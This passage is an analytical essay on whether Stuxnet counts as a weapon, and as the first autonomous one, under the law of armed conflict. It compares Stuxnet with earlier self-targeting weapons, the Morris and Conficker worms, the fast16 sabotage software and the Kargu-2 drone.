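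The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in which a group of international lawyers set out how existing law applies to cyber operations, defines cyber weapons as those "used, designed, or intended to be used" to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects (quoted in Biller and Schmitt, 2019, *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations*). This definition takes purpose into account, whereas a test based on physical damage alone would also count a badly written software update that wrecked a centrifuge. Stuxnet meets the definition however many centrifuges it broke, because its makers designed it to break them.

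Michael Schmitt, who led the lawyers behind the manual's first edition, told The Washington Times (2013) that they all agreed Stuxnet was an act of force. They disagreed on whether it was severe enough to be an "armed attack", which would have allowed Iran to respond in self-defence. The Arms Control Law blog post *Stuxnet an “Act of Force” Against Iran* (2013) took Schmitt to mean that the United States and Israel had violated the UN Charter, and agreed.

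But a finding about force concerns a state's actions and doesn't settle whether it used a weapon. Biller and Schmitt imagine an intruder who gains access to an industrial plant's controls and makes its machinery overheat. The intruder causes damage without using a weapon.

### The case that code is not a weapon

Schmitt edited the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, but two years later he and Biller rejected its definition. They argue that a weapon, in the law of war, must do its harm directly, with no other device or action in between. They looked at blast, heat, electricity, radiation, poisons and germs, and found that this directness set weapons apart from other things that lead to harm. Under their definition, if someone sets off a roadside bomb with a mobile phone, only the bomb is a weapon.

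Biller and Schmitt regard code as a message. Stuxnet sent instructions to the plant's control system, and the equipment caused the damage by carrying them out. They compare this to an air traffic controller who tells a pilot with a broken altimeter that the plane is at 2,000 feet when it is at 500. The pilot flies into the ground, but nobody would call the controller's words a weapon.

The comparison is weak because a pilot can doubt a message and the controllers at Natanz could not. Biller and Schmitt's argument also fits poorly with poisons, which they accept as weapons even though many work by interfering with the body's own functions. A nerve agent, for example, disrupts the signals between nerves and muscles, and the victim stops breathing. They reply that a biological virus can cause harm without the body doing anything, whereas a computer has to act on its instructions. That difference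 is a weak basis for deciding whether a worm that destroys machinery is a weapon.

States that have joined a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions must check that new weapons are lawful. Biller and Schmitt also worry that checking every piece of code would be a heavy burden, since operators often tailor code to one target or write it during an operation. That burden is a reason to want their conclusion, but it isn't evidence that the conclusion is right. It also hardly applies to Stuxnet, whose makers had months to consult a lawyer. Biller and Schmitt would still treat many such operations as a "method of warfare", subject to the rules that protect civilians.

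Biller and Schmitt acknowledge that most scholars tend to disagree with them, and Fidler, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says they challenge the prevailing view. Governments mostly seem to disagree with them too. According to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, the published positions of Australia, Germany, Finland and Switzerland support classifying cyber tools case by case. Austria's 2024 position, collected in CCDCOE's *Means and methods of cyber warfare*, explicitly includes software. The US Air Force and the British Ministry of Defence prefer the word "capability", though neither has publicly explained why.

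Stuxnet was a weapon on the more widely held view. But all of these definitions come from the law of armed conflict, and it is doubtful that this law applied, since neither suspected state was openly at war with Iran.

### Would the Geneva talks cover it?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their talks concern "lethal" systems, and nobody is known to have died because of Stuxnet. The convention itself also covers non-lethal weapons, and one of its five protocols bans lasers designed to blind. But all five deal with physical objects, such as mines and incendiary bombs.

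The working definition in the experts' drafts of 2024 and 2025 describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify or select a target, and attack it, without an operator's intervention. Stuxnet satisfies "identify or select" more easily than the Pentagon's wording, because the worm identified the controllers it targeted without help. But the definition requires a weapon and does not mention software on its own. A worm like Stuxnet would be covered only if governments agreed that code can be a weapon and stopped insisting on lethality. If a worm were built to kill people, they would only have to agree that code can be a weapon.

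The convention's review conference in November 2026 did not settle the matter. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority of states had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and early on 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to a Japanese news report, the experts will continue drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether the text should be binding.

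Løvold wants a treaty. He blames both countries in his headline, but in his account of the last hours only Russia holds out. He says the planned instrument has "no clear content", which leaves open whether it will cover software.

### Physical weapons before Stuxnet

Engineers had built weapons that found their own targets decades before Stuxnet. The table lists the main candidates, including one that only homed in on a target its crew had already found.

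| Weapon | In service from | What it did unaided | Who or what chose the target | Combat use before Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic torpedo (Germany, United States) | 1943 | Steered towards the noise of a propeller | The crew, before firing | Yes, in the Second World War |
| CAPTOR mine (United States) | 1979 | Waited in deep water, recognised the sound of a submarine and released a torpedo at it | The mine, among passing submarines | None known |
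| Phalanx gun (United States) | 1980 | Detected, tracked and fired at incoming missiles | The gun, among approaching objects | Yes, in 1991 |
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile (United States) | Early 1980s | Flew to an area, searched for a ship and attacked it | The missile, among ships in the search area | None |
| Harpy loitering munition (Israel) | 1990s | Circled over an area and dived on a radar that was transmitting | The munition, among radars in the area | None clearly documented |

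The acoustic torpedoes could home in on a ship without being able to tell one ship from another. German submarine crews had orders to dive after firing so that the torpedo would not turn back towards their own propellers. But the crew had still chosen a target before firing.

CAPTOR, the Tomahawk and Harpy all did more than that. Harpy, a loitering munition, more clearly chose its target than Stuxnet did. The Tomahawk is almost certainly the missile Hsu called the first fully autonomous weapon. But Healey's claim was about the first autonomous weapon anyone *used*, and the US Navy withdrew this version of the Tomahawk in the 1990s without firing it in combat.

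The main difficulty for Healey's argument is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles arriving too fast for a sailor to aim at. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American frigate *Jarrett* had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the nearby battleship *Missouri* released chaff, metal strips meant to confuse enemy missiles. The gun targeted the chaff and fired, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*. Nobody had selected that target or ordered the shots. So at least one navy had used autonomous fire in wartime almost two decades before Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges.

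Healey was right that crews were wary of the feature. In 1987, the frigate *Stark* had its Phalanx on standby when two Iraqi missiles struck the ship, killing 37 sailors. But wariness on some ships does not mean that militaries never enabled the feature.

A weapon can meet the basic definition even if someone is watching it, so Phalanx can count even though its crew can switch it off. It is still very different from Stuxnet, because it only defends its own ship, while Stuxnet attacked a plant in another country with no one able to stop it. To keep Stuxnet first, Healey would have to claim that it was the first *unsupervised* and *offensive* autonomous weapon in use. He did not say that, and Stuxnet would still have to count as having selected its targets.

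### Worms and sabotage code before Stuxnet

Self-spreading software is also much older than Stuxnet. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the Internet Worm, which guessed passwords and exploited flaws to copy itself from machine to machine. By a rough contemporary estimate it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet, and it slowed them badly by infecting the same machines repeatedly. It ran without further instructions, but it had no routine designed to cause damage, so it is a poor candidate for a weapon.

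Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers, is sometimes mentioned alongside Stuxnet. Each copy generated a daily list of web addresses where it might find new instructions. But Conficker appeared in November 2008, a year after the sample of Stuxnet 0.5, so it predates only the later Stuxnet versions with the speed attack. Its makers mainly used it to install spam software and fake antivirus programs.

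A much stronger rival came to light in April 2026. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes sabotage software whose main files are dated July and August 2005. The software copied itself between Windows computers on a network, using weak or default passwords, and installed a driver that inspected programs as the computer loaded them. When a program matched a set of 101 rules, the driver altered the program's calculations in memory. Because the software spread to neighbouring machines, anyone who repeated a calculation on a second computer was more likely to get the same wrong answer.

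SentinelOne could not say exactly what the sabotage was for. Symantec's *Fast16* identifies the targets as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two engineering programs that can simulate explosions. The code activated only when a simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only under the shock of an implosion, as in a nuclear bomb. It then reduced the pressures the program calculated, in one version towards 1 per cent of their true value. Symantec concludes that the makers wanted to disrupt research on nuclear weapons.

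Fast16 closely resembles Stuxnet. Both spread without help, recognised a narrow target by rules written in advance, and began tampering only when the process they were monitoring reached a certain state. Neither needed a person to approve the sabotage. If those features made Stuxnet autonomous, then fast16 was autonomous too.

It is less clear how much earlier fast16 was. SentinelOne's headline figure of five years counts to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010, whereas Symantec puts fast16 about two years before Stuxnet first became active. Stuxnet's oldest known servers date from November 2005, so its makers may have started work within months of the date on the fast16 files, or even earlier. These dates show only when someone built the software, but Symantec has indirect evidence that fast16 was used. Its rules cover nine or ten versions of the simulation software, and rules for an older version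 appear after those for a newer one, possibly because the victims went back to the older version when their results looked wrong.

Nobody has shown that fast16 destroyed anything. It corrupted numbers, so SentinelOne goes too far in saying it proves that states had "fully developed and deployed" sabotage against physical targets by the mid-2000s. Under the Tallinn definition, fast16 might not be a weapon. If disrupting an enemy's systems is enough to count as one, then fast16, not Stuxnet, was probably the first autonomous cyber weapon.

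### How one "first" became another

Stuxnet has a better claim to being the first cyber weapon to cause physical destruction. CCDCOE's *Stuxnet (2010)*, an entry in a legal reference work from NATO's cyber defence centre, says that people have seen it as the first cyber attack with destructive effects. The earlier candidates are weak. Thomas Reed, a former US official, wrote in 2004 that the CIA had blown up a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982 with doctored software, but nobody has produced good evidence for this. In 2000 an Australian engineer released sewage into parks and rivers by sending radio commands to pumping stations, but he gave the commands himself and didn't destroy equipment.

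Singer moves from this claim to Healey's in a single paragraph. He starts with Stuxnet's physical damage, then turns to the distance between the plant and the people who released it, and to the months between release and attack. He concludes that "by some definitions" it was the first truly autonomous weapon, but does not say which definitions. Distance and delay are weak evidence of autonomy, since a pilot can fly a drone from another continent and still choose every target, and a time bomb also explodes some time after someone decides to use it. His best point is that Stuxnet's makers sent it into places they could not expect to know, but the crew of a Harpy does much the same.

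The broken centrifuges are good evidence that Stuxnet was "first to destroy", but they are no evidence that it was autonomous. Biller and Schmitt's own examples show that either property can occur without the other. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid had physical effects, but people directed it. The Internet Worm ran without people directing it and had no physical effects.

Writers have since called newer machines the first autonomous weapon, or the first to hunt people. The best-known case is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's government had used drones and autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2 against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which it called "fire, forget and find". It did not establish that a Kargu-2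 had ever picked a target by itself, or that one had killed anyone while doing so. The manufacturer said that an operator has to approve each attack. Even if the panel was right about how the drones worked, they were used nearly thirty years after the *Jarrett*'s gun fired on the *Missouri*.
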